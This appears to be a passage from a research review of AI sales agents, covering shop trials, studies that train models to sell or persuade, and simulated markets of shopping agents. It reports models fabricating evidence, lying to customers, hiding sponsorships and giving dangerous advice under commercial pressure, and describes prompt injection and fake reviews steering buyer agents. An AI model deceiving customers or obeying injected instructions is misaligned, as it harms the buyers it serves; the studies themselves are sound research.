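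Disclosure may still reduce Javo's sales. Every visitor who was offered Javo saw the same notice, so the trial can't show how much it would have sold without one. Good sales by disclosed agents are therefore not evidence that disclosure has become harmless to sellers, and some sellers will still be tempted to omit it.

### What returns, ratings and complaints can show

Both projects cite stable product returns, along with ratings or complaints, as evidence that buyers did not suffer. This is somewhat reassuring, because an agent that regularly misled people about its products would probably cause more returns, but a fall in returns is better evidence. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping* that an assistant on a livestream selling platform raised sales by 3% and cut returns by about 13%.

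But people often keep things they regret buying, because returning them is a nuisance. The average order in the retail platform's chatbot trial was $27. If the goods are worth only $20 to the buyer, and returning them would take $10 worth of postage and time, the buyer does better to keep them and lose $7. The return rate therefore reflects only mistakes that lose the buyer more than a return would.

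Return rates also combine people who bought because of the AI with those who would have bought anyway. In the chatbot trial, the first group made up about 18% of buyers. The overall return rate was 2% higher with the chatbot, with a margin of error from 9% lower to 13% higher. If the chatbot didn't affect returns by the other buyers, people who bought because of it could have returned goods anywhere from half as often as usual to 75% more often. Fang and colleagues are right that returns did not measurably worsen overall, but the trial could have missed a large increase among people who bought because of the chatbot.

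The safety limits in the Javo trial are looser than they look for the same reason. Tannenbaum allowed the return rate to rise by half a percentage point from 4.1%, its level without an agent. Only about 7% of buyers would not have bought without Javo, so that group could have returned nearly 11% of its orders without exceeding the limit. Tannenbaum also allowed complaints to rise from 0.20 to 0.25 per 1,000 visitors. Since 92% of visitors never chatted, the rate among those who did could have quadrupled within that limit. Returns and complaints were both slightly lower with Javo, so there is no sign of either increase.

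Ratings have other weaknesses. About a third of buyers in the chatbot trial left a rating, and only 13% to 16% did in the trials of search, descriptions and notifications. Those who leave ratings may be unusually pleased or angry, and they usually judge the product rather than the advice. A buyer whom an agent steered to an excellent but overpriced vacuum cleaner may still give it five stars.

Some purchases can't easily be undone. In Tannenbaum's small pilot of sales prompts, a model playing a sales representative recommended a 24-month office contract to a buyer who might outgrow the space in six months. If the buyer had signed, the mistake would not have shown up in return rates. In the Javo trial, success for the financial advisers meant a booked consultation, which came long before the client could know whether the advice was good.

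Human auditors who read the conversations found problems that these measures miss. They found claims that the shop's data did not support in 0.15% of Javo's replies, compared with 0.56% for GPT-5.2. Javo's rate is low, but if its 452,000 conversations averaged about four replies each, some 2,700 replies would contain unsupported claims. The auditors also checked whether agents kept pushing after a customer had clearly refused, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

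### Where the extra sales came from

Neither project's results show how many of the extra sales came from rival shops. The platform's trials reached less than 3% of its active shoppers, too few for competitors to notice, and prices were the same with and without AI. As in the example with ten shops, the measured gain could be the same whether shoppers drew on savings or spent less at rival shops.

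Fang and colleagues checked whether people who spent more because of AI spent less elsewhere on the platform, and found no significant change. This makes it less likely that the AI merely moved purchases within the platform. But the researchers had no data on other shops and couldn't tell whether people had bought sooner than they otherwise would have. They also withheld the detailed results because the platform considers the data commercially sensitive.

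On the hotel sites in the Javo trial, displaced bookings may have inflated the result. If a visitor with Javo books the last room, a visitor without it can't. Revenue then rises in one group and falls in the other, although the hotel has sold no extra rooms. Tannenbaum planned to repeat the analysis without sold-out dates, but the paper gives no figures from it.

The trials were also too short to show whether customers came back. Most of the platform's trials lasted between a day and a month, and the longest lasted two months. The researchers followed returns for a year but had no data on repeat purchases or trust. The Javo trial ran for five months, which was long enough to include repeat purchases of coffee but not of sofas. If people gradually learn to regret what agents sell them, the first sign may be that they stop visiting, which neither project measured.

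To measure how much of the gain is new spending, researchers would have to give agents to some households or regions and not others, then track everything both groups buy, including from rivals and in later months. A shop has little reason to pay for this, because a sale is worth the same to it wherever the money came from.

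## What selling does to a model's honesty

Trials in shops measure purchases and refunds but rarely check whether what the agent told customers was true. Experiments on models can check this, because the researchers know which facts a model had. Researchers can also train a model to sell and compare its claims before and after.

### What an outcome-only reward teaches

Suppose a model writes two pitches for the same watch strap, and a group of customers picks the one they prefer. Training then makes the model more likely to write pitches like the winner, and the process repeats for a thousand other products. This is called rejection fine-tuning, because it discards the losing pitches. The training never checks a pitch against the facts about the product, so an invented detail becomes more or less common depending on whether customers prefer the pitches that include it.

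Even a small advantage can add up. If a share p of pitches contain an invented detail, and such a pitch beats an honest one with probability w, their share among the winners is:

new share = p² + 2p(1 − p) × w

A winning pitch can contain an invention either because both pitches in the pair did, or because only one did and it won. Suppose 10% of pitches start out with an invention, and a pitch with one beats a pitch without one 60% of the time. Then 11.8% of the winners contain an invention. If the model then writes inventions at that rate and training repeats, the share reaches 43% after ten rounds. If customers see through most inventions, so that pitches with one win only 40% of these matchups, the share falls to about 1% over the same ten rounds.

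Reinforcement learning works in a similar way but uses a numerical score. The model attempts a task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. If the reward depends only on the outcome, the score might be the price obtained or how far a listener's opinion moved.

### Training on simulated shoppers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 customers with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The customers saw two pitches and chose which product to buy. One training method used only the winning pitches, and the other also taught the model to predict the customers' comments. In both, the researchers instructed the models to stay true to the product description.

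El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new products. GPT-4o checked each pitch for claims that would probably count as deceptive selling under US law. Its labels matched those of human checkers in 18 of 20 examples.

| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57% |
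| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 40% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 6% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14% |

The absolute increases are much less alarming than the relative ones. Qwen's 57% rise was from about 9 misleading pitches out of 1,024 to about 15. The larger of Llama's two increases was from about 23 to 27. GPT-4o checked every set of pitches three times, and in two of those checks Llama's rate was the same before and after training on comments. The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different methods of training Llama.

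Qwen's results don't fit well with the idea that a model trades honesty for sales. Its misrepresentation rose the most in relative terms, yet it sold hardly any better. Perhaps training made its pitches more specific, and some of the added details were wrong. In one example from the paper, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Chance is another possible explanation, since the difference was only about five pitches.

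El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by traits such as age, income and education. This time Qwen sold better, winning up to 57.8% of contests, but its misrepresentation rose by less than 10%. Llama's rose by up to 47%, from 2.44% to 3.58%. Across both sets of customers, misrepresentation increased in all eight comparisons. The comparisons share some starting figures, so they aren't independent, but they suggest that training made the pitches somewhat less accurate. They don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

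The sales gains carried over to people. In a survey, 38 participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. El and Zou treat the 925 choices as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Participants chose between two pitches for the same product and spent no money, so the survey can't show whether better pitches would lead people to buy more.

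### Training to change a listener's mind

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. The study used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, a London court, between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and received a numbered list of the evidence. A larger model played a juror and reported the probability that the defendant was guilty after each of three exchanges. The list makes it fairly easy to identify claims the prosecutor invented, which is much harder in an open-ended sales chat.

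The prosecutor's reward was:

reward = juror's final belief − juror's starting belief + a small bonus for correct formatting

A neutral juror started at 50%, and a stubborn one at 10%. Before training, models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) moved the stubborn juror by 49 and 37 percentage points, respectively. After 100 rounds of training, both moved that juror by 86 points. The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a trial over a stolen bag of clothes, one trained model cited surveillance video from a pub, although the prompt had asked it to be honest about what it presented.

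Two features of the simulation made fabrication unusually effective. The juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so an invented witness was as persuasive as a real one. The stubborn juror was also told to discount vague arguments and demand specific, well-supported proof, which a prosecutor with a weak case could provide only by making something up. Real shoppers probably expect some exaggeration, but they may trust claims about a battery's capacity or a fabric's composition nearly as much as the juror trusted the evidence.

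Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 conversations, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and prompt. Ordinary logical argument was among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger change in the juror's belief, along with misrepresenting evidence and telling the juror what to believe. The reward didn't distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones, so training could settle on whichever the model found most easily.

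The habit carried over to a task outside the training, in which the model tried to persuade a buyer to view a house. The model knew the truth about up to five features, such as whether the house had a garage. Models trained only as prosecutors made substantially more false claims about the houses than they had before training, and the larger one made more than twice as many. A company that trains an agent on one product line can't assume that the effects will be limited to that line.

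### Lying and failing to recognize a falsehood

A false claim is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. To find out how often the models' fabrications were lies, Wei and colleagues asked the models whether each fabricated claim was a true fact about the case. They first asked outside the trial, giving the model only the evidence. They then restored the conversation to just before the fabrication and had the judge demand a truthful answer. If the model said the claim was false, they counted the original fabrication as deception. If it said the claim was true, they counted it as hallucination, the usual term for when a model produces falsehoods without recognizing them.

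The model's fabrications became more obvious as training went on, so any given version could spot the later ones more easily. But when Wei and colleagues showed the same claims to successive versions, the later versions recognized fewer of them as false. All versions did worse when asked during the trial than outside it. This last result is ambiguous, because a model might deliberately give the judge a false answer to win the case.

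Wei and colleagues added lessons on recognizing fabrications to the models' training. The models became almost perfect at the recognition test but used nearly as many dishonest tactics as before, which suggests that ignorance was not the main problem. A shop's sales agent may therefore contradict the catalog even with full access to it, and passing a product-knowledge test is weak evidence that the agent sells honestly.

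### Agents trained to bargain

In some sales, the agent also negotiates the price. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models haggle over cheap groceries. Suppose a seller can get $1.00 elsewhere for a bag of rice, and a buyer would have to pay $2.00 elsewhere. Any price in between benefits both and divides the $1.00 difference between them. In each round, both sides send a message and name a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint.

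GPT-5.2 rated honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being fully helpful even against one's own interest. Five untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew both sides' limits and the other side didn't. These scores mostly reflect misleading claims rather than outright lies, and people also hide their limits when they haggle. Despite the misleading claims, the better-informed side usually got less than half of the gains.

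Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, using its share of the gains as the reward. Training it as a seller raised prices by 35% or 47% of the total gains, depending on the training method, which is 35 or 47 cents in the rice example. Its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. With the more aggressive method, the average price was higher than the buyer's own limit, so the buyer would have been better off walking away. A model trained as a buyer also got better prices and became less honest, though its score fell by only about 0.35 points.

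Training raised profits and reduced honesty, but this doesn't show that the dishonesty caused the higher profits. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles, its messages remained bland while its offers became more extreme, so anyone who read only the messages would have missed most of the change. Two copies of this model also reached fewer deals with each other because each had learned to demand more, which reduced their combined gains by up to 14 percentage points.

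A reward for profit can also teach something useful. In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller to negotiate with several buyers over similar products. It learned to match buyers with the products they valued most, although it was rewarded only for its final profit and for following the rules of the exchange. But the measures the paper introduces cover only profit, matching and rule-following, so they would not show whether the seller told the truth.

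### Models that are only told to sell

Most shops rely on a prompt rather than training their own models. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, prompted eight models to sell products such as supplements, investments and trips. The most profitable products were also the most dangerous for the customer. The prompts varied in commercial pressure, from instructions to help customers find suitable products to instructions that made revenue the only goal and banned any warning that might make a customer hesitate.

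Another model played the customers, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for harm. With the strongest prompt, six of the eight models scored 7 or higher in 17% to 41% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did in 2%, and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Grok 4.1, which had the highest rate, told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that a cleaning product would give off toxic gas, then recommended it and told the customer to keep the door closed. None of the models became significantly more careful as the possible harm grew more serious, and five became less careful.

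Claude models scored best in a test that Claude judged, which is a reasonable cause for suspicion. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also rated Claude models higher than others, by about the same margin, and human ratings agreed closely with Claude's. A bigger limitation is that the simulated customers were designed to provoke bad behavior, and few legitimate shops would forbid safety warnings. The figures therefore show what models will do for a reckless operator, but not how often customers encounter that behavior.

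Even when Wu and colleagues only encouraged models to promote sponsored airlines, 18 of 23 recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. When a customer had asked for a different flight, models often brought up the sponsored one anyway. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers in these conversations. But in an average of 65% of the cases where models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not say it was sponsored.

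Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended payday loans to people in financial trouble, while every other model did so at least 60% of the time. But when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost always failed to say that the flight was sponsored. A company that tested only for false or dangerous advice would have given the model a top score and missed the undisclosed sponsorships.

In these tests, it is often unclear whether a model knew that it was misleading someone. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark that checks this first. The model answers a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund to their card. If it answers correctly, it then plays a customer-service agent for a company that would prefer not to pay. With only this incentive, 18 models made false claims in about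 24% of conversations on average. The rate rose to about 69% when they were explicitly instructed to deny the customer's claim and give a false explanation.

The results varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 made no false claims with or without an instruction to lie, and Claude Opus 4.8 made almost none. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in about 53% of conversations without the instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash made them in between 9% and 16% of conversations without the instruction, and in more than 85% with it. A commercial prompt's effect on honesty therefore depends heavily on the model, so a shop that switches to a cheaper one may change how honestly it treats customers even if its instructions stay the same.

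### Training models to stay honest

Honest tactics can also persuade, so it should be possible to reward success and discourage dishonesty at the same time. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reward that combines task success with a penalty for deception. The penalty covers the whole conversation because a misleading impression can build up over several replies.

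Wei and colleagues compared several remedies in their courtroom. The first was a prompt that defined 31 acceptable tactics and 11 forbidden ones, such as threats and false information. Before any training, this prompt reduced the number of forbidden tactics per game by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Some models were also trained on 614 conversations in which GPT-5.4 mini had persuaded without using forbidden tactics. This helped further at first, but the benefit faded once the models were trained on the juror's belief alone. In some cases, a model correctly listed the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning just before using them.

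Changing the reward was the remedy that lasted. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each kind of forbidden tactic a model used. The stubborn juror's belief could rise by at most 0.9, so using three kinds canceled out even a perfect result.

| Training | Forbidden tactics per game, smaller and larger model | Change in the juror's belief, smaller and larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Juror's belief only | Up by more than 25% | Up by 76% and 132% |
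| Guidance and penalties | Down by 57% and 55% | Up by 27% and 26% |
| Guidance, clean examples and penalties | Down by 72% and 61% | Up by 31% and 49% |

Combining all three gave the best trade-off. It made the models more persuasive than before training and much less dishonest, about level with GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 on both measures. But it lost more than half of the persuasiveness that unrestricted training had added. Penalties worked better against pressure tactics than against distorting facts, so the models still made some false claims.

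The same model set the penalties and measured the results, so the trained models may partly have learned what it would fail to detect. In a sample of 30 conversations, some with models trained with penalties, human reviewers agreed with its verdicts 95% of the time. That makes this less of a worry, but the sample is small.

Penalizing false claims would also do little to reduce steering, which rarely involved falsehoods in the book experiment. An agent could learn to avoid false statements and still not mention the cheaper product.

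### Would the same happen in a real shop?

Simulated shoppers never return goods, leave bad reviews or sue, and these consequences should make dishonesty less profitable. How much they help depends on what the shop counts as success. Suppose an invented detail raises the chance of a sale from 5% to 6%. Each sale brings in $30 of profit, and each return loses that profit and costs another $20. The honest pitch earns $1.50 per conversation. If a share r of misled buyers return the product, the dishonest pitch earns:

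0.06 × (30 − 50r)

This is more than $1.50 as long as fewer than 10% of misled buyers return the product. A shop that trains its agent on profit after returns would discourage the invention only if more than 10% of them did. A shop that trains on completed sales would encourage it regardless of the return rate. Real consequences can restrain an agent only if they affect its reward, or if someone notices them and intervenes.

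The trained models were also very small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models may make fewer mistakes and be more consistently honest, as the best results under commercial prompts suggest, but none of these studies trained a leading model to sell. Small models are still relevant because they are cheap to train and run, which makes them attractive to companies that sell agents to shops.

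Training for a company's benefit doesn't always make a model less honest. In the KnownLieBench study, training that rewarded outcomes favorable to the company didn't significantly increase lying, while training for honesty reduced it. The experiments were small and could have missed a moderate increase. Their results may also differ from those in the courtroom because training can only reinforce a tactic if the model tries it and the reward favors it.

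How much a seller loses by insisting on honesty may matter most. In the courtroom, the loss was large because the juror believed everything. It seems much smaller in other settings. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and Javo's restraint examples barely lowered its simulated sales. Many real sellers will accept losing 1% or 2% of their sales to protect their reputation, but competition will put far more pressure on them to drop honesty if it costs them a quarter of their sales.

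A vendor could test how sales training affects honesty by running three versions of a deployed agent: the original model, one trained only on sales, and one trained on sales with penalties for dishonesty. All three would get the same prompt and product data, and software would assign visitors to them at random. Checkers who didn't know which version they were reading would compare every factual claim with the shop's records. They would also note what the agent left out, such as a cheaper product that met the customer's needs. The vendor would then track returns, complaints and repeat visits after purchases, and repeat the comparison after each round of training.

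If sales training makes agents dishonest, the second version should make more false claims than the first, and the gap should widen with further rounds. The difference in sales between the second and third versions would show how much honesty reduces sales. The closest existing evidence is the audit of Javo's conversations, but it can't isolate the effect of learning to sell, because it compared Javo with a different model and Javo's training had restraint built in.

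The test would need to be much larger than El and Zou's. A vendor would have to check about 6,700 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misleading conversations from 0.91% to 1.43%. Javo had 452,000 conversations in five months, so at that rate its maker could collect enough for all three versions in about a week.

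## Simulated markets in which software buys

Even if sellers don't train honest agents, buyers can send their own software to shop for them. If flattery and false countdowns don't work on that software, sellers may gain little from using them. Few people shop this way yet, so most of the evidence comes from economic models and from simulated shops in which researchers decide what each customer wants.

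### The case for a buyer's agent

Suppose a shopper finds a kettle for $60, and looking for a cheaper one would take ten minutes, which the shopper values at $3. The shop can charge up to $3 more than its rivals and still make the sale. Software that checks fifty shops for a few cents removes nearly all of that margin. It checks the fiftieth return policy as thoroughly as the first, and switching to another shop takes the buyer almost no effort.

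An agent can also find information that no website lists. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) point out in *Magentic Marketplace*, a study led by Microsoft, that a person with an unusual request has to phone each business, while two agents can discuss it with little effort. Persuasion should also become less profitable. In Dai and Koh's model, the harm to buyers shrinks as their minds become harder to change, and an agent that ignores flattery makes this very hard.

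### How sellers would reprice

Sellers will change their prices once AI agents choose for buyers, and buyers don't always gain. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a shop that stocks two of three products of different quality. Without AI, people compare only those two and give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out more. An AI agent sees all three, knows how much each person cares about quality, and picks the best product for them. The shop decides whether its AI picks one product or only suggests two. Sellers know how the choice will be made when they set their prices.

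Suppose the products have 3, 2 and 1 points of quality, and the value people place on each point is spread evenly from nothing to $100. People give the less striking attribute three-quarters of its proper weight. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| | Best product | Middle product | Cheapest product | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, shop stocks best and cheapest | $81.82 | – | $13.64 | $79.34 |
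| No AI, shop stocks best and middle | $45.00 | $15.00 | – | $109.50 |
| Agent picks from all three | $57.69 | $15.38 | $3.85 | $102.00 |

If the shop used to stock the best and cheapest products, the agent brings in a middle product that competes with both. Prices fall, and nobody is worse off. If the shop used to stock the best and middle products, both prices rise, and buyers lose $7.50 each on average. About 58% of people keep buying the best product and pay $12.69 more for it. Only about 7% gain, mostly people who used to buy nothing and can now get the cheapest product.

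Prices rise in the second case because shoppers' excessive focus on price had forced sellers to compete hard on it, which kept prices low. The agent gives quality its full weight, so the seller of the best product can charge more.

A shop that earns its money from commissions would probably start with the products in the first row, because stocking two very different products weakens price competition and brings in the most revenue. Buyers then gain from the agent unless the middle product is barely better than the cheapest. But the shop's commission income falls by about a fifth in this example, even if it switches to the most profitable pair. Such a shop has a reason to keep agents out, as Amazon has done with Meta's, though Amazon may have other reasons.

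The results change again if the AI only suggests two products and the person chooses. Suppose someone gets $100 of value from product A, $80 from B and $40 from C, but counts only three-quarters of that value when choosing because price stands out. At first they see A at $60 and C at $20, and they buy A, gaining $40. An assistant then shows them A at $58 and B at $42. A is the better buy, with a gain of $42 against $38. But A's extra value over B seems like only $15 to them, and A costs $16 more, so they buy B. They end up $2 worse off than before, although the assistant ranked the products correctly and A became cheaper. Guo, Xu and Zhang call this the "alignment paradox."

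### How agents choose between offers

The model assumes that the agent always finds the best product. Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption on real language models in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest restaurant or contractor that met all of the customer's requirements, such as particular dishes and live music. A purchase that missed any requirement was worth nothing to the customer.

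When the agents received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With ordinary keyword search, the leading models still did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes. This supports part of the optimistic case, because the agents had to ask businesses for details missing from the search results.

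However, the agents chose worse when they were given longer lists. Going from 3 search results to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o. The gains fell by as much as 44% with GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they could see, so an agent that could compare every option may not do so.

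The agents also strongly favored the first offer they received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time. This doesn't hurt buyers if the offers are equally good, but it rewards businesses for answering quickly, and the agents may never consider a better offer from a slower business.

Some models were also easy to manipulate. The researchers added fake awards, invented reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants to businesses' descriptions. They also tried prompt injection, which means hiding text written as instructions to the agent in a description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and prompt injection often led them to send all of their payments to the manipulative business.

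Less blatant sales talk can work too. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two closely matched products and added one sentence to one of the listings. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With each of the six kinds of sentence they tested, models chose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or over $21 on a $100 pair of headphones.

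Some of this influence may be reasonable, because a product that 10,000 people chose may well be good. But one of the most valuable sentences was that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product, which is the same fact as the rival listing's statement that 1 out of 10 returns it. The tests mainly used GPT-4o, which was an old model by 2026.

Sellers' agents may also discover such tricks without being told to. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents instructed only to compete sold real software tools to other agents in a simulated market. The vendors' own descriptions had served buyers well, but with every model tested, the sellers' agents exaggerated what the tools could do. With one model, they exaggerated so much that buyers chose by position in the list. A buyer's agent gains little from being able to compare thousands of descriptions if none of them is reliable.

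### Dark patterns that catch software

Agents that use websites encounter the dark patterns that web designers created to influence people. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) gave agents 700 tasks, each with one dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked box for premium shipping. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) added dark patterns to 55 real websites and got a very different result.

| Test | People steered | Agents steered |
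|---|---|---|
| DECEPTICON, 600 tasks on artificial sites | 31% | 60% to 79% |
| DECEPTICON, 100 tasks on copies of real sites | 33% | 55% to 71% |
| SusBench, 313 tasks on live sites | 33% | 32% to 38% |

Both studies tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so the disagreement can't be due to one study using newer models. Cuvin and colleagues revised their artificial sites once to make them harder for an agent. This probably made agents look worse, but it doesn't explain the result on copies of real sites.

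The instructions may explain more. One DECEPTICON task was to buy the "best" air fryer. With so little to go on, an agent could reasonably rely on a claim that a product is popular. Fake signs of popularity steered agents in 60% to 94% of such tasks. SusBench's instructions were more specific, and agents there resisted fake popularity claims over 90% of the time. If this explanation is right, people who tell their agents exactly what they want will be much harder to exploit. However, SusBench included only 29 people, mostly young and well educated, so it could have missed a moderate difference between people and agents.

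Agents in SusBench tended to miss the same tricks that people miss. They missed hidden information, such as an extra fee that appears only after a click, between 85% and 92% of the time, compared with 82% for people. Buyers most need help with hidden fees, and the agents gave them no better protection than their own attention would. The agents were also bad at noticing options that a site had selected in advance.

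Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more susceptible to dark patterns, but their evidence is mixed. Dark patterns steered the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, 39% of the time and the largest 74%. However, the smallest completed only 12% of its tasks, so it may often have failed before reaching the dark pattern. The evidence from Gemini 2.5 Flash is better, because its rate rose from 38% to 71% when it could reason for longer. With little reasoning, it dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as "classic marketing." With more, it closed the pop-up but later took the promotion as a sign that the product might be good. But extra reasoning made no difference to OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was less susceptible than the older GPT-4o.

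*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested slightly newer models. GPT-5.1 resisted pop-ups and banners well, but it consistently went on to pay when the checkout total was 20% too high, even with instructions to check the total and stop if it was wrong. A few lines of ordinary code could do this check, so the weakness should be fixable.

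In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built a more general defense, in which a second model approves or blocks each click. Its training penalized approving a deceptive click ten times as heavily as blocking a good one. With one small agent, the defense cut failures caused by deception from 23.5% of tasks to 1.5%, and the agent completed more tasks.

The newest models in these tests date from late 2025. The leading models of late 2026 may do considerably better, but these studies can't show by how much.

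### Bargaining between unequal agents

Where prices are negotiable, the outcome also depends on how well each side's agent negotiates. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and houses. They gave the buyer's agent its user's budget and the seller's agent the wholesale cost.

When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models tested, played both sides, the buyer paid 6.1% less than the list price on average. The discount fell to 3.0% when GPT-3.5 replaced it as the buyer and rose to 17.4% when GPT-3.5 replaced it as the seller. Three weaker models paid 1% to 2% more as buyers, and received 7% to 14% less as sellers, than DeepSeek-R1 did when it played both sides.

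The seller's choice of model mattered much more than the buyer's. The best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points against a GPT-3.5 seller, while changing the seller's model changed a GPT-3.5 buyer's discount by up to 14.9 points. Discounts would probably shrink if both sides replaced a weak model with a strong one, so equally good agents can still shift the price in the seller's favor.

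Buyers' agents also often revealed their users' budgets when sellers asked, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. Some then paid more than the list price. The strongest models avoided this mistake. But across all models, agents with large budgets bargained less, and their discounts were up to 9 points smaller. A person who gives an agent access to a full bank account may therefore pay more.

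### Whom the agent serves

The agents in these tests lost money for their users by making mistakes, not by serving someone else's interests. Bansal and colleagues say this explicitly, and in Guo, Xu and Zhang's model, the AI ranks products without regard to the platform's income. Real agents cost money to run, and whoever pays for them may want something in return.

Suppose a shopping agent earns a 5% commission. It makes $9 if the buyer in the earlier example chooses the loud $180 vacuum cleaner, $6 if they choose the quiet $120 one, and nothing if it tells them to keep their old one. A flat fee per sale would remove the reason to recommend the expensive model, but not the reason to recommend buying something. Advertising gives the agent's owner a reason to favor whoever pays for promotion. A subscription paid by the buyer removes these incentives, as long as the owner doesn't also sell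 promotion.

How a platform makes money can affect how many questions its agent asks. Guo, Xu and Zhang cite a model in which a platform seeking conversions asks buyers few questions. A platform that earns commissions may ask more, because better matches let sellers charge higher prices. Those prices can cancel out the buyer's gain from the better match.

An agent whose income depends on what its user buys is in effect a seller's agent. Better technology doesn't solve this, because an agent that can compare every product can also work out how best to present a sponsored one. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues needed only a prompt to turn helpful models into promoters.

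Ownership matters as well as payment. Amazon's assistant can now find products on outside merchants' sites and buy some of them for customers, so it does much of what an independent agent would do, but Amazon still decides which products it shows. A buyer can't easily tell from one conversation whether such an agent puts the buyer's interests first. Checking requires tests that change only the commission, like those researchers have run on AI travel agents.

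### What happens outside the simulation

Simulations are good at finding mechanisms, such as the preference for first offers, and at showing which models are weaker than others. Their failure rates don't predict how often agents will fail in real use, because every task in the dark-pattern tests contained a trap. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey that found dark patterns on 11% of shopping sites. If every visit to one of those sites involved a dark pattern, an agent that fell for 70% of them would be tricked on about 8% of its visits to all shopping sites, and a person who fell for 31% would be tricked on about 3%. People also usually approve the final purchase, which gives them a chance to catch an unwanted extra, but not to notice a better product that the agent never showed them.

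Simulated customers also start out knowing what they want. In the Microsoft market, the researchers set the value of each meal at twice its average price. Such a market can't show whether people would buy more if shopping took no effort, or less if an agent told them what they could do without. Guo, Xu and Zhang cite a study in which voice shopping assistants increased spending, so agents that save people money on each item could still increase their total spending.

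The businesses in that market also did not learn from one sale to the next. Real sellers would test thousands of descriptions against the most popular agents and keep whatever worked, and the agents' makers would respond. Copies of one model tend to share the same weaknesses, unlike people, who fall for different tricks. A seller who finds a sentence that works on a popular agent can therefore use it on millions of customers at once, until an update protects all of them.

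## The enforcement record on dark patterns

Lawsuits are better evidence than simulations of how companies behave when they use testing to increase sales. Simulated sellers do what researchers set them up to do, whereas regulators can demand a company's memos and test results. The best-documented cases concern screens, not conversations, but the companies used the same kind of testing that can shape a sales agent.

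### How Amazon sold Prime

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, sued Amazon in 2023 over Prime, a subscription that includes fast delivery and video. Prime then cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), Prime brought in $25 billion a year in fees, and Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by the number of subscribers.

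Most new members started with a free trial that Amazon offered while they were buying something else. The offer appeared on a checkout page that shoppers had to respond to before they could continue. In a 2018 version, a large orange button read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping." Clicking it started a Prime trial, even if the shopper then abandoned the purchase. To decline, shoppers had to click a less prominent blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping." Only small print at the bottom gave the monthly price and explained that the subscription would continue until canceled.

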